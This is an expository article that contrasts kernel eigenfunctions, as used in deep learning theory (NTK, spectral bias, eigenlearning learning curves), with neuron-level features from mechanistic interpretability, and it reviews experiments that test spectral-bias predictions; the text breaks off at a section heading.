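# Kernel eigenfunctions and neurons: two kinds of feature in neural networks

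## What "feature" means for kernels and for neurons

A feature of a neural network is, loosely, a pattern in the input that the network has learned to respond to, such as an edge in an image, a negation in a sentence, or a slow wave in a signal. Two fields study features and use the word differently. Deep learning theory tries to work out what networks learn by analyzing the mathematics of training. Much of it uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similarly a model treats two inputs, and its features are patterns across inputs, such as the eigenfunctions of a kernel. Mechanistic interpretability examines the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs, and it looks for features there, in single neurons or combinations of neurons.

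Kernel theory can predict which patterns a network will learn early in training without referring to neurons. Whether those predictions can be used to identify which neuron to look at is a separate question, and explaining why requires some definitions.

### A network with one hidden layer

The smallest network in which both notions make sense has a single hidden layer. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel values, and computes

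f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j h_j(x), where h_j(x) = σ(w_j·x).

The sum runs over m hidden units, also called neurons. Unit j computes a weighted sum of the input's entries, using its weights w_j, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the total. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result h_j(x) is the unit's activation on x, and the output weight a_j sets how much that activation contributes to f. Training adjusts the parameters (all the w_j and a_j) by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce the error on the training examples.

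An activation is one number for one input. A unit's tuning is the whole function h_j, the pattern of its activations across all inputs. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle and a ReLU unit's weight vector points towards 40 degrees. The unit's tuning is then a bump that peaks at 40 degrees, falls away like a cosine on either side, and is zero over the far half of the circle.

### Two kernels from one network

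The hidden-layer kernel compares two inputs by their activations:

K_hid(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ_j h_j(x) h_j(x′).

It is large when the same units respond strongly to both inputs. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in the paper *Neural Tangent Kernel*, compares gradients instead. The gradient of the output at x is a list of derivatives ∂f(x)/∂θ_k, one for every parameter θ_k in the network, and each derivative gives the change in the output at x per small change in that parameter. The NTK multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up:

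K_NTK(x, x′) = Σ_k [∂f(x)/∂θ_k] [∂f(x′)/∂θ_k].

The NTK measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Suppose the output at x′ falls short of its target by r. With squared error and a small step size η, gradient descent on that example changes each parameter θ_k by η r ∂f(x′)/∂θ_k. This changes the output at another input x by about η r K_NTK(x, x′).

For the one-hidden-layer network the derivatives are easy to write down. The derivative with respect to a_j is h_j(x)/√m, and the derivative with respect to w_j is a_j σ′(w_j·x) x/√m, where σ′ is the slope of σ. Multiplying and adding gives

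K_NTK(x, x′) = K_hid(x, x′) + (x·x′) (1/m) Σ_j a_j² σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_j·x′).

The hidden-layer kernel is therefore the part of the NTK that comes from training the output weights a_j. The rest comes from training the input weights w_j, and it depends on the a_j, which the activations alone do not determine. If training changed only the a_j, the two kernels would coincide. Jacot and colleagues found the same split in deep networks, with one term for learning in the last layer and one for the layers below it. In a linear network, where σ leaves its argument unchanged, the input-weight term is just the dot product of the raw inputs, scaled by the size of the output weights (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024, *From Lazy to Rich*).

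Researchers call the NTK of a finite network, before or after training, its empirical NTK. To compute it for n inputs, they stack the n gradients as the rows of a matrix J, the Jacobian, and form J Jᵀ.

### Eigenfunctions

A kernel can act on a function of the input. Take a function φ and replace its value at x with a weighted average of its values everywhere, in which inputs more similar to x count for more and common inputs count for more than rare ones. Most functions come out of this with a different shape. An eigenfunction φ_i comes out with its shape intact, only multiplied by a number λ_i, its eigenvalue:

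∫ K(x, x′) φ_i(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λ_i φ_i(x).

Here p is the data distribution, the density from which the inputs are drawn. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) use this form in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. Different eigenfunctions are orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over the data, and any function the kernel can express is a weighted sum of them. Eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn, a tendency known as spectral bias. On a finite dataset, the integral becomes a sum over the n data points and the eigenfunctions become eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix of kernel values, so anyone with the data and the kernel can compute them.

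The circle makes this concrete. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, study an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which only the input weights and biases train. Its NTK for two points at angles x and z is

k(x, z) = (1/4π) (cos(x − z) + 1) (π − |x − z|),

where |x − z| is the angle between the points, at most π. The kernel equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/8 for inputs at a right angle and 0 for opposite ones. It depends on nothing except that angle.

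Now spread the data evenly round the circle and try φ(z) = cos(qz), a wave that repeats q times in one turn. Write z = x − u, so that cos(qz) = cos(qx) cos(qu) + sin(qx) sin(qu). The kernel has the same value at u and −u, so the sine term cancels in the integral. What remains is cos(qx) multiplied by

λ_q = (1/2π) ∫ k(u) cos(qu) du,

which does not depend on x. So cos(qx) is an eigenfunction, and the same argument works for sin(qx). Nothing in it used the particular formula for k. With evenly spread data, every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs has sines and cosines as eigenfunctions, and the formula matters only for the eigenvalues. For the kernel above they come to about 0.176 for the constant function, 0.113 for one wave per turn, 0.028 for two and 0.0056 for three.

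The sine and cosine of a given frequency share an eigenvalue, so any linear combination of them is also an eigenfunction. Such a combination is the same wave shifted around the circle, so the kernel determines the wave's frequency but not its phase.

The tuning of the ReLU unit that peaks at 40 degrees is a bump on one half of the circle. If the unit's weight vector has length one, the bump is the sum of a constant of 0.32, a single wave of height 0.5, a double wave of height 0.21 and smaller terms at higher even frequencies. Like an eigenfunction, the tuning assigns a number to every input, but it is not an eigenfunction here because it mixes several of them.

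Eigenfunctions also depend on the data, even when the kernel formula stays the same, because p is inside the integral. Basri and colleagues studied data on a circle where some stretches are denser than others. Within a stretch of constant density, the eigenfunction is still a cosine, but its local frequency is proportional to the square root of the density. In one of their examples, three stretches have densities in the ratio 1:2:4, so the eigenfunction oscillates twice as fast in the densest stretch as in the sparsest. Listing a network's eigenfunctions therefore requires specifying the distribution of inputs.

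### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

The NTK generally changes during training because its gradients depend on the parameters. In the lazy regime, the parameters move so little that the NTK stays almost fixed. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling of the weights, this happens as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Each activation barely changes, but the small changes across many units add up to a large change in the output. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the kernel and the hidden activations change substantially. Output scale also affects which regime a network is in. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that Chizat and colleagues published in 2019, in which a network with 200 ReLU units learns to imitate a network with three. When the larger network's output is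 multiplied by 0.1, its weight vectors grow and cluster around the three directions of the smaller network. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, but the error still falls because a tiny change in the weights produces a large change in the output.

### Two definitions of "feature"

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) compare the two usages in an appendix to *Alternating Gradient Flows*. In mechanistic interpretability, they write, a feature is a component of a network, such as a direction in activation space, that corresponds to a concept a person can interpret. In deep learning theory, the definition comes from the NTK. The gradient at x is the feature vector of x, and feature learning means that the kernel changes during training. They judge that the interpretability definitions are generally not mathematically precise, while the kernel definition is precise but offers limited interpretability.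 That seems a fair summary, though usage within each field varies somewhat more than it suggests.

The gradient feature vector for an input x has one coordinate per parameter, which for a large network means billions of coordinates, too many to read one at a time. The kernel's eigenfunctions, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give another feature vector for x with the same inner products, and hence the same kernel. Some theoretical work takes these eigenfunctions as the features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), for instance, builds on an earlier definition by Tsilivis and colleagues that ties each feature of the input space to one eigendirection of the kernel. We can call a feature of this kind, which consists of a pattern over inputs, a function-space feature.

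Interpretability researchers disagree more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that they call features:

- an individual neuron;
- a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons;
- an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set;
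- a node in a circuit, a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour.

An experimenter can change all of these features directly in the network. They are neuron-space features, in that each is defined partly by its place in the network.

The field began with neurons but largely moved away from them because many respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, a property called polysemanticity, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it were strongly active on the word "blue", stayed near zero on everything else, and shifted the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulated it. Because many neurons don't behave this way, the survey defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The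 integral equation for eigenfunctions has no such causal condition, since it contains inputs, a kernel and a density, and nothing that one could switch off.

The definitions do overlap, and this is where confusion gets in. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the activations of a layer as a sum over features, which in the notation used here is

h(x) = Σ_i s_i(x) v_i.

The vector v_i is a direction in the layer's neuron space, and the number s_i(x) measures how strongly the feature is present in x. So a neuron-space feature has both a pattern over inputs, s_i, and a location, v_i. An eigenfunction is only a pattern, since a kernel contains no information about location. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability research uses "feature" both for a property of the data and for the model component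 that represents it. Using one word for both makes it easy to mistake a proof about a pattern for a result about a component.

The two meanings of "feature" lead to different conclusions about an infinitely wide lazy network. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes the usual argument that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so any features read from the hidden neurons are also random. By that standard the network has learned no features. Yet it has learned the function, and the eigenfunctions describe the order in which it learned the function's components. The paper proposes another definition of features for the lazy regime. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looks for interpretable features in the eigenvectors of the empirical NTK, on the grounds that neurons and sparse combinations of them may give an incomplete list. As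 of 2026 researchers have not agreed on a definition, and Simon and colleagues list formally defining learned features as one of the field's open problems.

Part of this is a quarrel over a word. The part that isn't comes out in questions one can put to a particular network and check:

- What does the network learn first? On the circle, does it fit the slow waves before the fast ones?
- How many examples does it need before it gets a given pattern right?
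- What generalizes, in the sense of holding up on inputs outside the training set?
- Where is a feature? Which layer, and which unit or direction in that layer, carries it?
- What breaks if someone removes a part? Experimenters call this ablation: they delete a unit or a direction and see how the output changes.
- How does the network compute the feature, through which weights and from which earlier activations?

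## Theory: what eigenfunctions predict about learning

Kernel theory has formulas for the order in which a network learns patterns, the number of examples each pattern takes, and the error that remains on new inputs. All of them begin by writing the function to be learned, the target, as a sum of eigenfunctions:

f*(x) = Σ_i c_i φ_i(x).

If each eigenfunction is scaled so that its square averages to one over the data, then c_i² is the target's power in eigenfunction i. Because the eigenfunctions are orthogonal, the powers add up to the average of f*². Papers in this area call an eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue a mode.

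### The order of learning during training

Recall that a small gradient step on one example x′ changes the output at x by about η r(x′) K(x, x′), with K the NTK and r = f* − f the error still left. Average this over the data and shrink the steps until training runs continuously. The result is gradient flow:

df(x)/dt = η ∫ K(x, x′) r(x′) p(x′) dx′.

The target stays put, so r changes at the same rate with the opposite sign. Now write r as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients r_i. The integral only multiplies each φ_i by λ_i, so the equation splits into a separate one for each mode:

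dr_i/dt = −η λ_i r_i, which gives r_i(t) = r_i(0) exp(−η λ_i t).

Jacot and colleagues derived this decay for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. Each mode's error shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the errors in the other modes. On the circle, the eigenvalue is 0.113 for one wave per turn and 0.0056 for three, so the single wave's error decays about 20 times as fast. The squared error in a mode falls as exp(−2ηλ_i t), since squaring doubles the exponent.

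The derivation needs a fixed kernel. If the NTK changes during training, so do the eigenfunctions, and the modes stop decaying independently.

Jacot and colleagues saw the formula as a reason to stop training early. Modes with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and if training stops in time, the network has fitted the modes with large eigenvalues but not most of the noise.

The density p in this derivation describes the training examples. With a finite training set, gradient flow eventually fits every label exactly if the matrix of kernel values has no zero eigenvalues, whether the labels follow a smooth wave or come from coin flips. The decay formula alone therefore doesn't show which modes the network gets right between the training points.

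### How many examples a mode needs

Suppose an infinitely wide network starts with output zero and trains until it fits its n examples. The function it ends up with is the one that kernel ridge regression gives with the NTK and no ridge. Kernel ridge regression predicts

f̂(x) = Σ_j α_j K(x, x_j), with α = (K_n + δI)⁻¹ y,

where K_n is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values on the training inputs, y is the list of labels, and I is the identity matrix. The ridge δ is a number that one chooses, zero or larger. With δ = 0 the prediction passes through every label, and larger values trade some of that fit for a smaller, smoother function. Studying the network after training thus becomes a problem in regression, and an old one. Peter Sollich had worked out average error curves for a close relative, Gaussian process regression, around 2000.

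Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, split the error curve into one curve per mode. They worked out how the solution changes when one more random example is added, then treated the number of examples as a continuous variable, which gave them a differential equation they could solve. In one step, they approximated the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. They got the same formulas from a second derivation, which used the replica method from statistical physics.

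Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, rederived these results in a form that is easier to read. Their central quantity is learnability. Take eigenfunction φ_i as the whole target, train on n random examples, and compute the overlap between the learned function and φ_i, meaning the average of their product over the data. The learnability L_i is that overlap, averaged over training sets. It is 0 if the regression picks up nothing of the mode and 1 if it recovers the mode fully. To a good approximation,

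L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ), where κ solves Σ_i L_i + δ/κ = n.

The number κ is the same for every mode and works as a threshold. Learnability is near 1 for modes with eigenvalues far above κ, exactly 1/2 when λ_i = κ, and near 0 for modes with eigenvalues far below κ. Adding examples lowers κ, so modes with progressively smaller eigenvalues become learnable.

For data spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, this happens in stages. The eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on the circle, and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. In d dimensions, there are roughly d^k/k! harmonics of degree k. Bordelon and colleagues found that when the number of training examples n grows in proportion to d^l, the regression has learned every degree below l, part of degree l, and nothing of higher degrees. In 100 dimensions there are 100 linear patterns,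 about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones, so each stage takes far more data than the one before.

### The budget

With no ridge, the equation for κ reduces to Σ_i L_i = n, so the total learnability over all modes equals the number of training examples. The formula for each L_i is approximate, but this sum is exact. Simon and colleagues proved it for every training set on which the kernel matrix is invertible.

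This is because kernel regression is linear in the labels, so a matrix T turns the target's coefficients into the learned function's coefficients. The overlap for mode i is the diagonal entry T_ii, and the sum of the diagonal entries equals the trace of K_n(K_n + δI)⁻¹. When δ = 0, that matrix is the n-by-n identity, so its trace is n. A positive ridge δ makes the trace smaller, which reduces the total learnability by the same amount.

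Raising one eigenvalue while holding the others fixed can therefore only help that mode and only hurt the rest. This also means that no kernel is good at everything, since the choice of kernel only affects how the same n units are divided among the modes.

The parity problem, deciding whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones, shows how much this can rule out. For a rotation-invariant kernel, which includes the NTK of any fully connected network, the eigenfunctions on bit strings are the parities of subsets of the bits. When d is odd, the parity of the whole string has the smallest eigenvalue among 2^(d−1) of these eigenfunctions, so its learnability L is at most an equal share of the budget, n/2^(d−1). The test error on a target of power one is never below (1 − L)². For 21 bits, reducing the error to 0.25 therefore requires at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible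 strings. A function can be easy to program, as parity is, and still have a small eigenvalue.

### The test error

For a target with coefficients c_i and labels with random noise of variance σ², Simon and colleagues give the test error as

E = n / (n − Σ_i L_i²) × [ Σ_i (1 − L_i)² c_i² + σ² ].

The bracket contains the error of the average prediction. Averaged over training sets, the learned coefficient on mode i is L_i c_i, which falls short of the target by (1 − L_i)c_i. The σ² term is there because E is measured on test labels as noisy as the training labels. The error on clean test labels is E − σ².

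The factor in front comes from scatter. Two training sets of the same size give somewhat different learned functions, and the variance of the learned coefficient on mode j is E L_j²/n. This holds even for modes that the target does not contain at all, because on a finite sample a pattern that is present partly resembles patterns that are absent. Adding the scatter over all modes gives

E = [bracket] + E Σ_j L_j²/n,

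and solving for E yields the formula. The factor is always above one. It is also the error that results from training on pure noise of variance one, so Simon and colleagues call it the overfitting coefficient.

### An example with 100 modes

Take a kernel with 20 modes at λ = 1 and 80 modes at λ = 0.1, and train on 40 examples with no ridge and no noise. The equation for κ is

20/(1 + κ) + 8/(0.1 + κ) = 40,

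which rearranges to 20κ² + 8κ − 3 = 0. The positive solution is κ ≈ 0.236. Each top mode then has a learnability of 1/1.236 ≈ 0.81 and each low mode 0.1/0.336 ≈ 0.30. The 20 top modes take about 16.2 units of the budget and the 80 low modes 23.8, for a total of 40. More than half of the budget goes to the low modes, although no single one of them gets much.

The squared learnabilities sum to about 20.2, so the overfitting factor is 40/19.8 ≈ 2.02. A target with unit power has a test error of 2.02 × (1 − 0.809)² ≈ 0.07 if all its power is in a single top mode, and 2.02 × (1 − 0.298)² ≈ 1.00 if it is all in a single low mode.

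An error of 1.00 is what we would get by ignoring the data and predicting zero everywhere, even though the regression has recovered 30% of the mode. The shortfall accounts for 0.49 of the error, and scatter into other modes adds another 0.50, which cancels the gain. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Examples | κ | Learnability, top mode | Learnability, low mode | Overfitting factor | Test error, top-mode target | Test error, low-mode target |
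|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.12 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.28 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 40 | 0.236 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.092 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 2.79 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.032 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 5.23 | 0.005 | 0.31 |

For the low-mode target, training on a few examples gives a higher error than training on none. Simon and colleagues found that, without a ridge, the error initially rises for every mode whose eigenvalue is below Σλ²/(2Σλ). Here that threshold is 20.8/56 ≈ 0.37, well above the low-mode eigenvalue of 0.1. With so few examples, the regression fits the labels mostly with top modes, which the target does not contain.

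Training time also separates the two groups. Suppose the network trains on the full data distribution instead of 40 examples, and training stops at ηt = 3. The error coefficient of a top mode has then fallen to exp(−3), or 5%, of its starting value, and that of a low mode to exp(−0.3), or 74%. Their squared errors have fallen to 0.25% and 55% of their starting values.

When there is noise, more data can increase the error, because the overfitting factor multiplies the noise. With σ² = 0.1, the error on a top-mode target rises from 0.28 at 40 examples to 0.53 at 80 and 1.02 at 90. The error rises because the regression fits the noise more exactly as the number of examples approaches the number of modes. This is a form of double descent, in which error falls, climbs to a peak, and falls again. Canatar and colleagues showed that the peak comes entirely from the scatter and that a suitable ridge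 removes it.

In the same setup, a ridge of δ = 20/3 at 40 examples raises κ to exactly 0.5. The learnabilities drop to 0.67 and 0.17, and the ridge uses a third of the budget. For a noiseless top-mode target, the error doubles from 0.07 to 0.15. But the overfitting factor drops from 2.02 to 1.38, so the ridge reduces the error for this target once σ² exceeds about 0.13.

A ridge can also model the effect of stopping training early. Simon and colleagues match a ridge of δ to a training time of n/δ, building on a proof by Alnur Ali and others that the two methods generalize very similarly. When the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, κ depends almost entirely on the elapsed time early in training, and almost entirely on the number of examples later. Simon and colleagues use this to explain the "deep bootstrap", a 2020 observation by Preetum Nakkiran and others that, after a given number of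 training steps, a network's test error hardly depends on the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it.

The formulas in the example take only the eigenvalues, the target's coefficients, the number of examples, the ridge and the noise as inputs. Hidden units affect these inputs only through the kernel, which merges their contributions by summing over units or parameters. A network with ten layers and a network with one would therefore have the same entries in the table if their kernels had this spectrum. For the same reason, the theory applies to any system with a measurable kernel, and researchers have used it on recordings from mouse cortex.

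### Cumulative power

Real targets spread their power over many modes. To describe the spread, Canatar and colleagues order the modes from the largest eigenvalue down and define the cumulative power

C(k) = Σ_{i≤k} c_i² / Σ_i c_i²,

the fraction of the target's power in the top k modes. C(k) climbs from 0 to 1. If it climbs fast, most of the target is in modes with large eigenvalues, and the target and the kernel are well aligned.

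Canatar and colleagues proved that, without noise, a target with a higher curve has a lower error at every sample size, relative to its total power and for the same kernel and data distribution. The argument takes two steps. Let E_i be the test error for a target of power one in mode i. Modes with smaller eigenvalues have larger errors, so E_1 ≤ E_2 ≤ … ≤ E_N. A mixed target's relative error is the average of the E_i, weighted by the share of power in each mode, and that share is C(i) − C(i−1). Rearranging the sum gives

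relative error = E_N − Σ_{k<N} C(k) (E_{k+1} − E_k).

None of the differences in parentheses is negative, so raising C(k) anywhere can only lower the error.

In the 100-mode example, a target with 90% of its power in the top 20 modes (C(20) = 0.9) has an error of 0.17 at 40 examples. A target with only 10% of its power in those modes has an error of 0.90 at 40 examples and needs 88 to reach 0.17.

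The theorem compares targets under one kernel. Canatar and colleagues warn that comparing two kernels on one target also requires their eigenvalues, because a kernel could have a steep cumulative curve but poorly distributed eigenvalues. In practice people use the curve more loosely. Canatar and colleagues used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare telling 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The eigenvalues were very similar for both tasks, but C(k) rose faster for 0s and 1s, and that task needed fewer examples. The images differ between the tasks, so the theorem does not strictly cover the comparison, and Canatar and colleagues call the explanation heuristic.

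### Assumptions, and a case where they fail

The formulas assume squared error, a fixed kernel, and training and test inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. They predict the average error over training sets, and the error from a particular small training set can be noticeably higher or lower.

The most criticized assumption in the derivations is that the eigenfunctions' values on a random input behave like independent Gaussian random numbers. They are not independent, since every φ_i(x) is computed from the same x. On the circle, for example, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency always satisfy sin² + cos² = 1. The predictions can still be accurate if this difference has little effect on the error, which is mostly the case on images. The formulas for L_i and E rely on the Gaussian assumption, but the exact budget does not.

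*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) gives a simple case in which the difference still matters. The inputs are single numbers, and the target is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. The data thin out near the boundary at zero, where their density is proportional to |x|. The kernel is the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance. Without a ridge, the true test error shrinks as 1/n, while the theory predicts n^(−4/3). Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 10, rather than the predicted factor of about 21.

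Almost all of the error comes from the gap around zero, between the last negative training point and the first positive one. The learned function in that gap depends on just those two points, and their positions vary from one training set to the next however large n is, so the averaging that the formulas rely on never takes place. With a large enough ridge, many points influence the function near the boundary and the predictions become accurate again. The required ridge shrinks as n grows. Without a ridge, the predicted exponent for data of this kind is right only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. I expect the formulas to fail mainly where data are low-dimensional and the fit is exact.

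Mathematicians have been replacing the Gaussian assumption with checkable conditions. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) derives learning curves for high-dimensional data on general domains. It assumes, among other things, that the eigenvalues fall into blocks with a regular scaling and that the functions in the leading blocks are not concentrated on a few rare inputs.

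*On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR* (Liu, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) makes no distributional assumptions and gives a bound on the error rather than a prediction. It compares the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the training set's kernel matrix with those for an ideal training set of the same size. According to the bound, the error on a new input is small if the target lies along eigenvectors that the sample estimates well, with large eigenvalues and wide gaps to the neighbouring eigenvalues. Gaps matter because a small disturbance can mix two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. The bound is probably too pessimistic in such cases. For example, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues on the circle, but mixing them does no harm to a regression that learns both equally well.

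Liu and colleagues also argue that training error is nearly useless for predicting test error, because any kernel matrix of full rank can fit any labels. They are clearly right when there is no ridge, but I think the claim goes too far when there is one. In the eigenlearning formulas, training error equals test error times (δ/nκ)². This ratio does not depend on the target, so anyone who knows the eigenvalues can calculate test error from training error. In the example with δ = 20/3 and κ = 0.5, training error is one ninth of test error for every target.

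(Both sides of this disagreement accept the basic point about alignment: targets along the leading eigenvectors generalize, and targets along the trailing ones don't.)

### Predicting learning curves from the data

Using the formulas on a real dataset requires building the kernel matrix on a large sample, finding its eigenvectors and projecting the labels onto them. The older literature calls the test-error formula the "omniscient risk estimator", an apt name given how much one has to know beforehand.

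Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a way round the kernel matrix. They start from the covariance of the data, which has a set of principal directions and a variance γ_i along each. For a rotation-invariant kernel, they propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials in the coordinates along those directions. The first Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, where z is a coordinate scaled to variance one. A product of such polynomials with degree α_i in direction i has the approximate eigenvalue

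λ = c_ℓ × Π_i γ_i^{α_i}, where ℓ = Σ_i α_i is the total degree.

The constants c_ℓ (unrelated to the target's coefficients c_i) come from expanding the kernel in powers of the dot product x·x′, with c_ℓ/ℓ! multiplying the ℓ-th power. The choice of kernel enters only through these constants.

We can derive the polynomials by treating the kernel as a list of features 1, x, x² and so on, each with much less variance than the one before. The largest mode is then nearly constant and the next nearly linear. The third has to contain x², but x² is not orthogonal to the constant, so we subtract its average, γ, to get x² − γ, the second Hermite polynomial up to scale. If the data are Gaussian, continuing this way gives the whole Hermite series. Data spread uniformly over an interval would give the Legendre polynomials instead.

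The eigenvalue formula predicts the order in which the regression learns patterns. For example, the kernel exp(x·x′) has every c_ℓ equal to 1. If the data has variance 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, a linear pattern in the wide direction has eigenvalue 0.1, a quadratic pattern in the wide direction has 0.01, and a linear pattern in the narrow direction has 0.001. The regression therefore learns the quadratic pattern in the wide direction before the linear pattern in the narrow one. Spectral bias roughly means learning simple patterns first, where simplicity depends on both the degree of the polynomial and the variance of the data.

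Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limits where the kernel varies slowly compared with the spread of the data. For real data, they treated it as a hypothesis to test. They measured the target's coefficients from the labels, after making the polynomials orthogonal on the actual sample so that power shared by overlapping polynomials was not counted twice. This measurement does not involve the kernel, so the same coefficients can be used for many kernels. From the coefficients and the data covariance, they predicted test error as a function of sample size on the image datasets CIFAR-5m and SVHN. On ImageNet they predicted, constant factors included, how many examples it takes to learn chosen polynomials of the images.

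The method needs constants c_ℓ that fall off quickly enough. For the ReLU NTK and other kernels that are not smooth where the two inputs coincide, it also needs data of high effective dimension, so that all inputs have about the same length. The data must also be close enough to Gaussian, which is separate from the assumption that eigenfunction values are Gaussian. The predictions get worse as the data get simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to small tabular datasets, because the coordinates of complex images look more Gaussian. The ordering of the eigenvalues also matched the order of learning in networks outside the lazy regime, where the theory does not obviously apply.

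### Generalizing on the way to memorizing

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) applies the theory to a problem where, unlike in the cases so far, the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without further training. In the paper's version, each task is a linear function y = β·x with its own vector β. Each input to the model contains several noisy pairs (x, y) from one task and a final x, and the model has to predict the missing y. The main illustration has 16 training tasks in five dimensions, with seven pairs per input.

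There are two ideal solutions. The memorizing solution takes a weighted average of the 16 known tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. The generalizing solution does ordinary ridge regression on the pairs and works for any β. Training optimizes only for the training distribution, where the memorizing solution is the best possible, so it is puzzling that models find the generalizing one.

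Turnbull and Simon worked out approximate eigenfunctions for rotation-invariant kernels on these inputs. They are polynomials, and their eigenvalues fall with degree. The memorizing solution contains terms of every degree. As the number of examples grows, the regression first learns the average of the training tasks, then the terms up to degree three, which together come close to the generalizing solution. Degree three is natural because the leading term of ridge regression multiplies the final x by an earlier x and its y. The higher-degree terms, learned later, move predictions towards the 16 known tasks. Error on training tasks keeps falling, while error on new tasks falls and then rises. The predicted curves matched kernel regression on up to 50,000 examples. They extend to 10¹² examples, and full memorization appears only far beyond the tested range.

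Other researchers had seen the same rise and fall of in-context learning in transformers, the architecture behind language models, and most explained it by competition between a generalizing circuit and a memorizing one. Turnbull and Simon's kernel regression goes through the same sequence, even though its features are fixed and it has no circuits that could form or compete. So competing circuits are not necessary for the effect, but a transformer that shows it may still contain them. Finding out would require looking inside the transformer.

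## Experiments: testing the predictions on trained networks

The formulas in the last section assume a fixed kernel, but the NTK of an ordinary network changes during training. To test whether eigenfunctions still predict what such a network learns, researchers usually pick targets with known eigenvalues, train a real network on them, and check whether it learns the targets with large eigenvalues faster or better.

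### Waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. On MNIST, they added waves to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's best validation score, but high-frequency noise hardly affected it, because the network reached that score before fitting that noise. They also tracked learning along the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel and saw the same order. That kernel was not the network's own NTK, so the result is evidence of a general preference for smooth functions.

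In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) predicted that the time to learn a wave of frequency k on the circle should grow as k², because the NTK's eigenvalues shrink as 1/k². They trained networks on single waves until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The measured exponent was 1.94 for networks with one or five hidden layers and 2.11 for a residual network with ten. On the sphere, where theory predicts an exponent of 3, they measured 2.87 and 3.13. They scaled the predicted curves to fit the data, so the experiment tests how training time grows with frequency but not the absolute training time.

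Their most telling result came from networks without bias terms (the constants that units usually add to their weighted sums). For these networks, the NTK has an eigenvalue of zero at frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on. The bias-free network made no significant progress on a wave of frequency 3, but learned the faster wave of frequency 4 without trouble. The tuning of the units explains this, because the bump of a bias-free ReLU unit has no odd frequencies above 1, so no sum of such bumps contains a wave of frequency 3. The eigenvalues therefore predict which waves a network will learn better than the rule of thumb "slow waves first" does.

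Uneven data also breaks the rule of thumb. In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues found that learning a wave of frequency k on the circle takes time proportional to k²/p, where p is the local density of the data. A wave of frequency 4 in a dense region therefore takes about as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1 in a region with one sixteenth of the density. In one demonstration, by the time the network had fitted the low-frequency part of the target in the sparse region, it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region. This matters for early stopping because a network can fit noise where data are plentiful before it fits the signal where they are scarce.

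### Shortcuts in clustered data

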